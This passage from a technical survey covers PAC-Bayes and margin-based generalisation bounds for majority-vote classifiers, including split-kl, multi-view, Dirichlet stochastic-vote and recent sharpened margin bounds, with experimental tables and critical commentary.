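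In simulations with 100 and 1,000 draws, Wu and Seldin compared the split-kl inequality with the kl inequality and two Bernstein-type inequalities, which are tighter when the variance is low. One estimates the variance from the sample. The other is the "Unexpected Bernstein" inequality that Mhammedi and colleagues had used. It uses the average of the squared values and needs only one step.

- When few draws took the middle value, the kl inequality was best or close to it and the split version was nearly as good.
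- When most draws took the middle value, the kl inequality fell behind, while the split version kept up with the best Bernstein inequality.
- When nearly all the other draws were 1 rather than −1, the split version beat all the others around the point where 60% of draws took the middle value.

For variables spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein inequality with an estimated variance gave the tightest bound when the variance was low and the sample was large enough.

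The gain was smaller on majority votes. Wu and Seldin repeated the experiments with forests and mixed classifiers, replacing the Bennett inequality with either the split-kl or the Unexpected Bernstein inequality. Both new bounds were consistently tighter than the Bennett version, and on mixed classifiers they were often the tightest of the bounds compared. On forests, the split-kl version was about as tight as the tandem bound, and the Unexpected Bernstein version was often slightly tighter.

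For randomised linear classifiers with informed priors, the split-kl inequality applied to the excess loss did no better than the ordinary kl theorem. Wu and Seldin attribute this to the informed prior, which already makes the divergence small and so leaves little to gain from a low variance. The inequality was more useful later, in recursive PAC-Bayes.

### Data with several sets of features

Hennequin, Zitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Weighted Majority Vote Learning*, extended these methods to data described by several sets of features, called views. A photograph, for example, can have one view for its colours and another for its textures. Each voter uses the features of only one view. The learner sets a weight for each voter within its view and a weight for each view. In the majority vote, each voter's weight is multiplied by the weight of its view.

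The bounds carry over, except that the divergence term becomes the divergence for the weighting over views plus the average divergence within the views. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this sum equals the divergence between the combined weightings of all the voters. The bound is then an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for an ensemble in which each voter uses some of the features.

Hennequin and colleagues replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence, which for a parameter α > 1 is

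D_α(ρ‖π) = [1/(α − 1)] ln E_π[(ρ(h)/π(h))^α]

The Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as α approaches 1, and for α above 1 it is never smaller. Using it therefore cannot tighten the bound if the other terms stay the same, as Hennequin and colleagues acknowledge. It can serve as a different penalty during training, with its own α for each view. When the algorithm learned α, most values were between 1.05 and 1.5, fairly close to the Kullback-Leibler case.

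Hennequin and colleagues minimised multi-view versions of the factor-two bound, the tandem bound and the C-bound, using the penalty method from *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*. The voters were decision trees, and the most detailed results come from images of handwritten digits with six sets of features. They compared the multi-view vote with an ordinary ensemble trained on all the features joined into one list. The multi-view vote generally had the lower test error, but the joined features often gave a smaller bound, probably because the multi-view bound has to account for two weightings. When they added random noise to the two most useful views, the algorithm moved weight away from them.

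In some experiments with more than two labels, the tandem bound for single views was lower than the test error. Hennequin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on small datasets, but a valid bound already accounts for overfitting and should fail at most 5% of the time. Chance variation in a small test set or a violated condition of the theorem is more likely.

### The tightest bound and the best vote

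In all three groups of experiments with trained weights, the bound with the lowest value often produced a worse vote. The next table compares ensembles whose weights minimise the factor-two bound with those whose weights minimise the tandem bound.

| Experiment | Factor-two bound: bound / test error | Tandem bound: bound / test error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-bounding algorithms, mean of 16 datasets | 0.313 / 0.083 | 0.393 / 0.059 |
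| Wu and colleagues, forest on Letter | 0.386 / 0.141 | 0.450 / 0.040 |
| Hennequin and colleagues, digits 5 and 6, multi-view | 0.367 / 0.107 | 0.448 / 0.047 |
| Hennequin and colleagues, digits 4 and 9, multi-view | 0.432 / 0.154 | 0.600 / 0.091 |

The factor-two bound can have a low value and still be a poor training objective. A bound's value depends on its constants and on how precisely the sample determines its terms, and the factor-two bound does well on both when voters are accurate. Training depends only on how the bound ranks different weightings, and the factor-two bound ranks them badly because it ignores whether the voters' errors overlap.

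On the forests, by contrast, the Bennett bound was the loosest of the bounds that use pairs of voters, but its weights gave a lower test error than the tandem bound's on six datasets, a higher one on USPS and the same on the other nine. The improvements were at most 0.15 percentage points. Much of the looseness came from the grids, and Wu and colleagues left the grid terms out when optimising the weights, adding them back only for the final bound.

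Each of these bounds holds for every weighting at once, so an analyst can choose the weights with one bound and certify the vote with another, provided that the two bounds split δ between them. On the Letter forest, the weights that minimise the tandem bound have a Gibbs risk of 0.180 on the out-of-bag examples, so the factor-two bound for that vote is 0.36 plus an allowance for sampling error. That total may well be lower than the tandem bound of 0.450.

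## 2021: Randomising over whole majority votes

The factor-two bound, the tandem bound and the C-bound all limit the vote's risk indirectly, through how often one or two randomly drawn voters err. Zantedeschi and colleagues avoided this with the stochastic majority vote, a predictor that randomly draws a whole vector of voting weights and then has all the voters vote with those weights.

Langford and Shawe-Taylor had already sampled whole weight vectors in 2002, but only as a step towards a bound on a fixed vote. Zantedeschi and colleagues made the random vote itself the classifier and trained it by minimising its bound.

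### Applying the theorem to votes instead of voters

The PAC-Bayes theorem also covers infinite sets of classifiers, so it applies to the set of all majority votes MV_θ of m fixed voters, where θ is a vector of non-negative weights that sum to one. The prior P and the posterior Q are then distributions over weight vectors. Let R(Q) be the average risk of MV_θ when θ is drawn from Q, and let R̂(Q) be the average empirical risk. The theorem bounds R(Q) in the same way as the Gibbs risk, with KL(Q‖P) as the divergence.

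The earlier bounds applied to randomly drawn voters, and extending them to the majority vote introduced the factors of two and four. That step is unnecessary when the classifiers in the theorem are already majority votes.

R̂(Q) is now hard to compute because it averages over infinitely many votes. Zantedeschi and colleagues chose a family of distributions for which both R̂(Q) and the divergence have exact formulas.

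### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution produces random vectors of non-negative weights that sum to one. It has one positive parameter α_j for each voter, and its density is proportional to

θ_1^(α_1 − 1) × θ_2^(α_2 − 1) × … × θ_m^(α_m − 1)

Let α₀ be the sum of the parameters. The average weight of voter j is α_j/α₀, so the average vote depends only on the ratios between the parameters. A larger α₀ makes the draws cluster more closely around that average. If every parameter is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. If the parameters are well below 1, most draws give nearly all the weight to a few voters.

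A simple way to draw such a vector is to draw an independent gamma variable with shape α_j for each voter and divide each by their sum. The closed form for the risk follows because a sum of independent gamma variables with the same scale is also a gamma variable, whose shape is the sum of their shapes.

### The chance that a random vote errs

For a given example, let a be the total parameter of the voters that are wrong and c the total parameter of those that are right. The error weight W of a drawn vote is then one gamma variable with shape a, divided by the sum of itself and another with shape c. This ratio has a beta distribution with parameters a and c. The drawn vote errs when W is at least 1/2, which has probability

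P(W ≥ 1/2) = I_½(c, a)

Here I_x(c, a) is the regularised incomplete beta function, the probability that a beta variable with parameters c and a is at most x. R̂(Q) is the average of this function's values over the sample. The formula uses only two totals for each example, c and a, regardless of the number of voters.

When a and c are whole numbers, I_½(c, a) is the chance of at least c heads in a + c − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If the ten voters of the running example each have parameter 1 and four of them are wrong, then a = 4 and c = 6, and the chance of at least six heads in nine tosses is 130/512, or about 0.254. The table gives the same probability for other totals, also with equal parameters.

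| Total α₀ | Error chance, one voter wrong | Four wrong | Seven wrong | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.254 | 0.910 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 1.000 | 0.053 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

With a total close to zero, each draw puts almost all the weight on one voter, so the stochastic vote behaves like the Gibbs classifier. As the total grows, the stochastic vote approaches the fixed vote. The learner can choose any total in between, but a larger one usually means a larger divergence from the prior.

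### The divergence and the number of voters

For a posterior with parameters α_j and a prior with parameters β_j, whose sum is β₀, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ln[Γ(α₀)/Γ(β₀)] − Σ_j ln[Γ(α_j)/Γ(β_j)] + Σ_j (α_j − β_j)[ψ(α_j) − ψ(α₀)]

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm.

This divergence tends to grow with the number of voters. With a uniform prior and a posterior parameter of 10 for each voter, it is 7.0 for ten voters and 76 for 100. In both cases, KL(ρ‖π) is zero for drawing single voters with equal weights. Zantedeschi and colleagues add that the bound does not account for redundancy, so it treats 100 near-copies of one voter like 100 different voters.

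Picking out a few useful voters also leads to a large divergence. In the running example, giving equal weight to ten of the 74 voters produces a divergence of 2 when the classifier draws single voters. When it draws whole majority votes, the divergence is 44.7 if the prior gives each voter a parameter of 0.1 and the posterior raises the chosen ten to 20 and leaves the rest unchanged. With a uniform prior and a posterior that raises the ten to 60, the divergence is 137.

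The bound is still much tighter than the earlier ones. With the sparse prior, the drawn votes err on 5.1% of the sample even if the other 64 voters are wrong on every example. The theorem then limits their average risk to 0.077 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, while the lowest bound on the fixed vote so far was 0.205.

### Training

The learner minimises the upper bound on R(Q) over the parameters α_j by gradient descent. On an example that the vote classifies correctly by a wide margin, the chance of an error is almost zero and barely changes with the parameters, so training concentrates on examples near the threshold. The tandem bound instead penalises every pair of voters that err together, even on examples where the margin is wide.

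The divergence keeps the total α₀ from growing too large. In a test with four decision stumps and 50 examples, minimising only the sample error made the parameters grow without limit, and the draws converged to a single vote. Minimising the full bound made the parameters settle at moderate values.

The exact gradient involves a hypergeometric series that can be slow to evaluate. Zantedeschi and colleagues therefore also offered a Monte Carlo version, which works for distributions other than the Dirichlet too. In each step it draws a few weight vectors, ten in the main experiments, and measures the error of those votes. The error of a single vote is a step function of W, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the algorithm replaces it with the sigmoid

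1/(1 + exp[−100(W − 1/2)])

The sigmoid is 0.007 at W = 0.45, 0.5 at the threshold and 0.993 at W = 0.55. It affects only training, and the final certificate for a Dirichlet posterior still uses the exact formula.

Both versions also work with more than two labels. The formula then counts an error whenever the wrong voters hold at least half the weight, which may overstate the vote's risk. For voters trained on the data, Zantedeschi and colleagues used cross-bounding, with a separate Dirichlet posterior for the forest trained on each half of the sample.

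### How tight the bounds were

The first test was two-moons, an artificial problem with two interlocking half-circles of points. The voters were decision stumps, each weak on its own, but some combination of them separates the classes perfectly. Zantedeschi and colleagues report these bounds:

| Method | 16 stumps | 128 stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-two bound | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Tandem bound | 0.54 | 0.48 |
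| C-bound | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Binomial bound, 100 voters drawn | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Stochastic majority vote | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Minimising any of the first three bounds selected too few stumps to separate the classes. Minimising the binomial bound gave a good classifier, but the bound was loose. The stochastic vote had the lowest bound with both sets of stumps, but its bound tripled with the larger set, as expected from the growing divergence.

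The main experiments used stumps fixed in advance on seven binary datasets, and two forests of 100 trees on six multiclass datasets (those with more than two labels). All priors were uniform, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the bound and then the test error for ten of the datasets, the last four of which are multiclass.

| Dataset | Factor-two | Tandem | Binomial | Stochastic vote, exact |
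|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 0.758 / 0.257 | above 1 / 0.250 | 0.882 / 0.257 | 0.478 / 0.300 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.765 / 0.292 | above 1 / 0.305 | 0.796 / 0.278 | 0.425 / 0.309 |
| Mushroom | 0.123 / 0.046 | 0.213 / 0.046 | 0.115 / 0.011 | 0.049 / 0.014 |
| Phishing | 0.258 / 0.113 | 0.357 / 0.101 | 0.246 / 0.068 | 0.135 / 0.081 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.495 / 0.235 | 0.606 / 0.229 | 0.362 / 0.124 | 0.152 / 0.118 |
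| Adult | 0.469 / 0.221 | 0.533 / 0.170 | 0.411 / 0.162 | 0.249 / 0.225 |
| Pendigits | 0.210 / 0.083 | 0.168 / 0.030 | 0.086 / 0.032 | 0.045 / 0.033 |
| MNIST | 0.468 / 0.224 | 0.444 / 0.143 | 0.306 / 0.145 | 0.155 / 0.145 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.531 / 0.255 | 0.583 / 0.211 | 0.440 / 0.213 | 0.224 / 0.213 |
| Protein | above 1 / 0.549 | above 1 / 0.633 | above 1 / 0.604 | 0.669 / 0.655 |

The stochastic vote had the lowest bound on all 13 datasets, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the bound was within about one percentage point of the test error. Its predictions were no better than those of the other methods. The exact version had a higher test error than the weights from the tandem bound on all six datasets with more than two labels, though mostly by small amounts. It had a lower test error than the binomial method on only two of the binary datasets.

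Adult is the clearest case of a tight bound on a poor classifier. The weights from the tandem bound gave an error of 17.0%, while the exact stochastic vote had 22.5%. The Monte Carlo version had an error of 24.07% in every run, about what always predicting the more common label would give. Zantedeschi and colleagues suspect that noise in the data generally explains the lack of improvement, because the training loss treats a narrow win like a wide one. When they added noise to two-moons, the exact version and the binomial method got worse fastest, and their advantage disappeared once the noise variance exceeded 0.35.

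The errors on the datasets with more labels look too high. The error on MNIST is about 14% here, against 3.1% for the forests of Masegosa and colleagues, and on Protein it is 55% to 66%, against 33%. These test errors probably also count every example where trees that predict a wrong label hold at least half the weight. With ten labels, the correct one often wins with less than half. If so, the figures overstate the error of the vote for every method in the comparison.

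In 2026 Bastian and colleagues reran the comparison on 15 datasets with a sparser prior, setting every parameter to 0.5. The stochastic votes again had lower bounds than the factor-two, tandem and binomial methods on every dataset. The exact version was unstable on the Splice dataset, where its mean test error was 14.4% with a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points, compared with a mean of 7.1% for the binomial method. It was also slower to train, taking about 5,000 seconds on MNIST, compared with about 2,300 for the Monte Carlo version and 2,200 for the tandem bound.

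The choice of prior also affects accuracy. In the 2021 experiments, priors that favour sparse votes helped on Protein, where a few trees did best. On MNIST, priors concentrated around equal weights worked better.

### New weights for every prediction

The guarantee applies to a classifier that draws new weights for each prediction. Like the Gibbs classifier, it can give different answers for the same input, and how often this happens depends on the total parameter. In the running example, with a total of 10, a drawn vote errs about a quarter of the time on examples where four of the ten voters are wrong. With a total of 200, it errs on them about once in 440 draws, but its answers for inputs close to a tie remain unpredictable at any total.

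The bound also limits only the average risk over the draws, so a particular draw may do worse. A user who wants a fixed vote can take the average weights α_j/α₀. By the same argument as for the binomial bound, the fixed vote's risk is at most twice the average risk of the drawn votes, which gives a bound of 0.155 in the running example.

The doubling removes most of the advantage in the experiments. The doubled bound is 0.310 on MNIST and 0.447 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.306 and 0.440 for the binomial bound. The doubled bound is lower than all three competing bounds on only two of the 13 datasets, Mushroom and Cod-RNA. The binomial method might have done better still if the number of voters drawn had been tuned instead of fixed at 100.

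Later work used Dirichlet distributions to prove margin bounds for fixed votes. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) showed that the factor of two is only the worst case for the vote with average weights. Bastian and colleagues instead prove a bound for a single vote that the user draws at random and keeps.

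## 2013 to 2025: Margin bounds made sharper

Breiman had raised two objections to the margin explanation of boosting: arc-gv had higher test error despite its larger margins, and a bound based on the smallest margin was sharper for large samples than the 1998 bound. Reyzin and Schapire had addressed the first. Gao and Zhou addressed the second in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010, journal version 2013), where they proved a bound that uses the same information as the 1998 bound but is sharper than Breiman's.

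### One formula for two cases

Let L be the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most θ. Without the constants and the dependence on δ, the 2013 bound is

R(MV_ρ) ≤ L + O(√(L × A) + A), where A = ln|H| · ln n/(θ²n)

The bound holds for all weightings and thresholds θ at once. If no example has a small margin, L is zero and the penalty is A, as in Breiman's bound. If L is a sizeable constant, the penalty is of order √A, as in the 1998 bound. For values of L in between, the penalty changes smoothly from one form to the other.

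Gao and Zhou's proof follows the one from 1998 but replaces Hoeffding's inequality, which allows the same error for rare and common events, with an empirical Bernstein inequality. On 10,000 examples, the observed frequency of an event with probability 1% has a standard error of 0.001, compared with 0.005 for an event with probability 50%. The error term in the Bernstein inequality depends on the variance estimated from the sample, so the penalty is smaller when small margins are rare.

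Two hypothetical votes, each with 100 voters and 10,000 training examples, show how the 2013 formula differs from Breiman's. The uneven vote has a margin of 0.05 on ten examples and at least 0.5 on the rest, while the even vote has a margin of exactly 0.1 on every example. Ignoring constants, a penalty based on the smallest margin is 1.70 for the uneven vote and 0.42 for the even one, so the even vote scores better. The 2013 formula allows θ to be set just below 0.5 for the uneven vote, with the ten examples counted as errors, which gives a total of 0.02.

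Gao and Zhou's result answers only Breiman's theoretical objection, though they called it a complete answer. In Breiman's experiments, arc-gv had larger margins across the whole distribution, so for the same set H the new bound would also be lower for arc-gv. Explaining the test errors still requires Reyzin and Schapire's point about tree depth.

Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that includes the average margin, which Reyzin and Schapire had recommended as a measure, and a quantity related to the spread of the margins. Its main constant is 18 times larger. Gao and Zhou showed that the average alone is not enough by constructing three votes with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

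### What a lower bound adds

An upper bound may be far above the true risk because its proof is loose. Ruling this out requires constructing a data distribution, a set of voters and a vote whose risk matches the bound up to a constant factor. No bound that uses only n, θ, |H| and L can then be smaller by more than a constant factor.

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gave the first margin-based generalisation lower bounds for majority votes. The construction uses about ln|H|/θ² input points. One point has almost all of the probability, and each of the others has probability 1/(10n), so a sample of n examples misses about 90% of these rare points. The rare points have random labels, so a learner can only guess the labels of those it has not seen. The risk is therefore of order ln|H|/(θ²n). But there are few enough points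 that, for a suitable H, some vote has a margin of at least θ on the whole sample.

The √L term comes from noisy labels. Each point has a preferred label, which appears with probability (1 + α)/2. A learner needs about 1/α² examples of a point to identify its preferred label, and the sample contains too few.

This result applies to every learning algorithm, but it lacks the factor ln n in A. A second theorem recovers that factor in the term without L, but it shows only that a bad vote with large margins exists for the sample, not that every algorithm would choose one. The upper bound covers all votes, so the existence of one bad vote is enough to show that the bound cannot improve when L is close to zero.

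The upper and lower bounds still differed in the square-root term. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, raised the lower bound on this term to √(L · ln(1/L) · ln|H|/(θ²n)) and conjectured that this is its true value. The upper bound had ln n in place of ln(1/L), which makes it larger by a factor of only about 1.75 when n = 10,000 and L = 0.05.

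These are worst-case results, and the constructions require θ below 1/40. A real ensemble's risk can be far below the value the formula gives.

### Infinite sets of voters

A decision stump can place its threshold anywhere, so the set of all stumps is infinite and ln|H| is useless. The bounds then use the VC dimension d of H instead. In the 2013 bound for this case, ln|H| · ln n becomes d · ln(n/d) · ln n. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, reduced this to

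d · ln(x) · ln²(ln x), where x = θ²n/d

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and θ = 0.2, the logarithmic factors fall from about 64 to 6.3, again without the constants.

The proof compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size n. On these 2n points, a finite list of functions can approximate the output of every possible vote to within θ/2, and a union bound covers the list. A list that matched outputs over the whole range from −1 to 1 would be too long. Høgsgaard and Larsen make it much shorter by cutting off each vote's output at ±θ, since only values near zero decide whether a margin is small.

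The result also improves the guarantee for AdaBoost. If each round finds a voter whose weighted error is at least γ below 1/2, then after about (ln n)/γ² rounds AdaBoost has margins of order γ on all training examples, and the bound applies with L = 0. An existing lower bound shows that AdaBoost's risk can exceed the best achievable order, d/(γ²n), by a factor of ln(γ²n/d).

Høgsgaard and Larsen proved that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own sample, removes this factor on average over samples. Earlier work needed five classifiers. The three-way vote errs only where at least two of its members err. If each member errs on an input with probability p, any two both err with probability p². The theory assumes noise-free labels.

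### Two terms that the 1998 proof dropped

For finite H, Larsen and Schalburg proved in November 2025 that the conjecture from 2020 is right. There is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all weightings and all θ between √(e · ln|H|/n) and 1,

R(MV_ρ) ≤ L + c{√(L[ln(e/L) · ln|H|/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n]) + ln(θ²n/ln|H|) · ln|H|/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n}

The improvement comes from a step that the 1998 proof had treated crudely. That proof compares the vote with a random poll of N voters. For any one poll, the vote's risk minus L is exactly the sum of three differences:

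- the probability that the poll's margin is at most θ/2 on a new example, minus the frequency of this in the sample
- the probability that the vote errs on a new example while the poll's margin is above θ/2, minus the sample frequency of examples where the vote's margin is at most θ and the poll's is above θ/2
- the sample frequency of examples where the vote's margin is above θ and the poll's is at most θ/2, minus the probability that the vote is right on a new example while the poll's margin is at most θ/2

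Schapire and colleagues dropped the subtracted quantities from the last two differences, which is valid because it can only raise the bound. But the remaining terms are of order exp(−Nθ²/8), which does not shrink as n grows. N must therefore be about ln n/θ² to make them small, and the union bound over such large polls introduces the factor ln n.

Larsen and Schalburg kept both negative terms. Averaged over polls, each of the last two differences is then at most the gap between the true mean and the sample mean of a single function of the vote's margin. Such a gap shrinks with n, provided that the function has no jumps or steep slopes. They removed the jump by joining the pieces with a straight line between margins 0 and θ, which keeps the slope below (c/θ) exp(−Nθ²/c). A standard argument then limits the gap to the order of

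exp(−Nθ²/c) · √(ln|H|/(θ²n))

With this extra factor, N only has to be about ln(e/L)/θ². For θ = 0.2 and L = 0.05, that is about 100 voters instead of 230, apart from constants. Polling fewer voters reduces the union bound's contribution, and the ln n in the margin bound becomes ln(e/L).

The table shows how much each formula adds to L for 100 voters, n = 10,000, θ = 0.2 and L = 0.05, taking every constant as 1 and leaving out the terms with δ.

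| Bound | Term that depends on L | Other term | Total added to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | none | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gao and Zhou | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Koltchinskii and Panchenko's 2002 bound has the penalty √(ln|H|/(θ²n)), which would add 0.11. The newest bound is therefore only slightly better here, but its advantage grows as L falls. It is still open whether a similar improvement is possible for sets of finite VC dimension.

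### Why these formulas are not certificates

The theorem guarantees that some constant c works for every distribution, but the proof does not compute it, so a user cannot certify a vote with the formula. If c were 10, the 2025 bound would add about 1 to L in the example above and be vacuous. Each theorem also has its own constant, so the table shows how the bounds depend on n, θ and L, but not which would be lowest on a given dataset.

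One version of the 2013 bound has explicit constants. In the same example, with δ = 0.05, it gives 2.7 and falls below 1 only at about 36,000 training examples. The explicit formula from 1998 gives 0.52, although it shrinks more slowly as n grows.

PAC-Bayes methods had also produced explicit margin bounds. *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) gave a general method for turning guarantees on randomised classifiers into margin bounds when the randomised predictions stay close to a fixed value. For majority votes, a sharpened form of its bound still uses polls and gives 0.66 in the example.

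### Dirichlet draws in place of polls

The same two researchers and Zantedeschi then replaced the polls with the Dirichlet distributions of the 2021 stochastic majority vote. Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, use the random weights only in the proof, and the guarantee covers the fixed vote with weights ρ. Let kl⁻¹(q, b) be the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most b. For a threshold θ and prior parameters β chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all K > 0 at once,

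R(MV_ρ) ≤ kl⁻¹(L + t, [KL(Dir(Kρ)‖Dir(β)) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n) + t

where t = exp(−(K + 1)θ²/4). Their paper defines the margin as half the usual one, and the formula here uses the usual margin. The theorem also holds for more than two labels.

The proof draws a weight vector from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters Kρ, whose mean is ρ. If the fixed vote errs on an example, the drawn vote's margin there is at most θ/2, unless it exceeds the fixed vote's margin by more than θ/2, which happens with probability at most t. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then relates the true frequency of small margins among the drawn votes to their frequency in the sample. Going back from the drawn votes to the fixed vote on the sample adds another t.

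The number of voters does not appear in t. On any example, only the total weight of each group of voters matters, such as the group that predicts the correct label. These totals also follow a Dirichlet distribution with the same total parameter K, so merging 1,000 voters into two or three groups does not make the draws less concentrated.

However, the exponent in t seems to be too large by a factor of two. With two labels, K = 700 and an example on which the vote is tied, a randomly drawn vote has a margin above 0.1 with probability about 0.004, but t is only 0.0009 for θ = 0.2. The known tail bound for the beta distribution gives exp(−(K + 1)θ²/8) instead. The calculations below use this safer value, which roughly doubles the K needed.

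For the example's 100 voters, with equal weights and a uniform prior, the bound is then about 0.09, compared with 0.08 with the published exponent. Equal weights are an easy case because they stay close to the prior.

The running example is a harder test, since ten of the 74 voters share nearly all the weight. Suppose the prior gives every voter a parameter of 0.1, and the posterior raises only those ten to 200. With θ = 0.19, the bound on the fixed vote is 0.082, even if the other 64 voters are wrong on every example. The 2001 margin bound gave 0.30, the best bound based on drawing individual voters gave 0.205, and doubling the risk of the stochastic vote gave 0.155. A test on 10,000 new examples would give 0.0555.

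The gain comes from a smaller divergence. The safer t is the same as the penalty for a poll of K + 1 voters, so a Dirichlet distribution with a total of K = 2,006 approximates the vote about as well as a poll of 2,007. But the poll's divergence is KL(ρ‖π) = 2 for each voter drawn, or about 4,000 in total, while the Dirichlet distribution's is about 70 and grows only with the logarithm of K.

The Dirichlet bound requires every voter to have positive weight, because a weight of zero makes the divergence infinite. The older poll-based bounds allow zero weights, and for some weightings they are informative when the Dirichlet bound is not.

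### How close the bounds came to the test error

Biggs and colleagues used ten datasets with 306 to 70,000 examples. The voters were either decision stumps fixed in advance, for the five datasets with two labels, or forests of ten trees trained on half of the training data. For the forests, they computed the bounds on the other half. They tried 1,000 values of θ, divided δ among them, and searched for the best K at each one.

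The first experiments compared the new bound with the earlier margin bounds on the two-label datasets. The earlier bounds were often weak or vacuous, while the new one was close to the test error in almost all cases. On Adult with stumps, the first search for K gave a poor bound, but a wider search lowered it to 0.36, below the earlier bounds.

They then applied the new bound to weights that other methods had learned by minimising the factor-two bound, the tandem bound, the binomial bound or the doubled Dirichlet bound. In every case, the new bound was lower than the one the method had minimised, and in most cases it was very close to what a test set would give. A user can therefore choose the weights by any method and certify the vote afterwards.

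The threshold count L has zero gradient, so a learner cannot minimise this bound directly. For training, Biggs and colleagues replaced L with the average frequency of small margins among the drawn votes, which has a closed form like the one for the stochastic vote. With forests, the resulting certificates were no higher than those of the other methods on any of the ten datasets, and test errors were competitive. With stumps, training sometimes stopped at a poor local minimum.

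These results are for small forests and would be worse for larger ones. At a total of K = 1,400, the divergence from a uniform prior is 19 for ten equally weighted voters and 92 for 100. Biggs and colleagues also suggest that practitioners could use their test data to train stronger voters, since the certificate does not need a test set. In their forest experiments, though, they trained the trees on only half of the training data.

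### Do margins explain boosting?

Biggs and colleagues see the weakness of earlier bounds as a possible failure of margin theory, and their own results as support for the theory. That support is indirect because their bound depends on the weights as well as the margins, so two votes with identical margins can have very different certificates. Their experiments also do not include boosting, which builds its voters from the same data that the margins come from.

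Modern gradient boosting, in which each new tree outputs real numbers that correct the current vote, provides evidence that margins alone do not explain generalisation. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, using trees of the same size and 200 rounds. The last column measures how far the individual trees' outputs lie from the vote's output.

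| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost / LightGBM | Mean margin, AdaBoost / LightGBM | Spread of outputs, AdaBoost / LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 3.3% / 2.9% | 0.170 / 0.028 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Boone | 5.9% / 5.5% | 0.311 / 0.082 | 0.92 / 0.06 |
| Higgs | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.075 / 0.018 | 0.99 / 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% / 26.0% | 0.148 / 0.142 | 0.97 / 0.21 |

LightGBM had the lower test error on all four datasets despite its smaller margins. The difference comes from the trees' outputs rather than their depth, since LightGBM's trees were as deep as AdaBoost's or deeper. On Forest Cover, only about one in 5,000 of LightGBM's outputs was above 0.95 in absolute value, and most were close to zero. If one tree classifies an example with full confidence and the next 99 output zero, the margin falls from 1 to 0.01, but the prediction does not change.

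Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound that multiplies 1/θ² by the spread of the voters' outputs, with the product never falling below 1/θ. On Forest Cover, LightGBM's mean margin is six times smaller than AdaBoost's, which would raise 1/θ² by a factor of 37, but its spread is 39 times smaller, so the two effects nearly cancel. The refinement changes little for AdaBoost, because when voters output only +1 or −1, the spread on an example is one minus the squared margin, which is close to 1 for small margins. The bound's constants are unspecified, and Grønlund and colleagues do not consider it proof that small outputs are the only explanation.

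## 2020 to 2026: Guarantees for a single fixed majority vote

Most users want one classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input. The earlier medical example gave one reason, and *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025), since revised as *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, gives another. Random weights could obscure how the classifier reached a prediction that people need to interpret, for instance to check it for unfair treatment.

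The factor-two bound, the tandem bound and the C-bound apply to a fixed vote but are loose. The bounds for stochastic majority votes are tight but must be doubled to cover a fixed vote. Biggs and colleagues closed much of this gap in 2022 with a margin bound. Two other approaches need no margin threshold. One draws the weights at random once and keeps them, and the other uses the exact relationship between the risk of a fixed vote and that of a randomised classifier.

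### Keeping one draw

A disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound applies to a single classifier drawn at random from the posterior, and it holds with high probability over both the sample and the draw. The user learns a posterior, draws one classifier from it and uses that classifier for every prediction. Bastian and colleagues trace the idea to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret, both in 2007. Rivasplata and colleagues gave general theorems in 2020, as did Viallard and colleagues in 2024.

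Drawing from a weighting over voters would leave the user with a single voter. In September 2026 Bastian and colleagues therefore applied these theorems to the stochastic majority vote, where each draw is a whole vector θ of voting weights. Let P be the prior over weight vectors, and let Q_S be the posterior that the learning algorithm produces from the sample S. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S and the draw of θ from Q_S,

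kl(R̂(MV_θ)‖R(MV_θ)) ≤ [ln(Q_S(θ)/P(θ)) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

The penalty is the log of the ratio between the drawn vector's density under the posterior Q_S and its density under the prior P. Its average over draws from Q_S is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q_S‖P), so a typical draw has about the same penalty as the stochastic vote.

The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem. Consider the product

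exp[n kl(R̂(MV_θ)‖R(MV_θ))] × P(θ)/Q_S(θ)

and average it over samples and over draws of θ from Q_S. Averaging over the draws multiplies the product by Q_S(θ), which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so Maurer's limit of 2√n on the exponential moment applies. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

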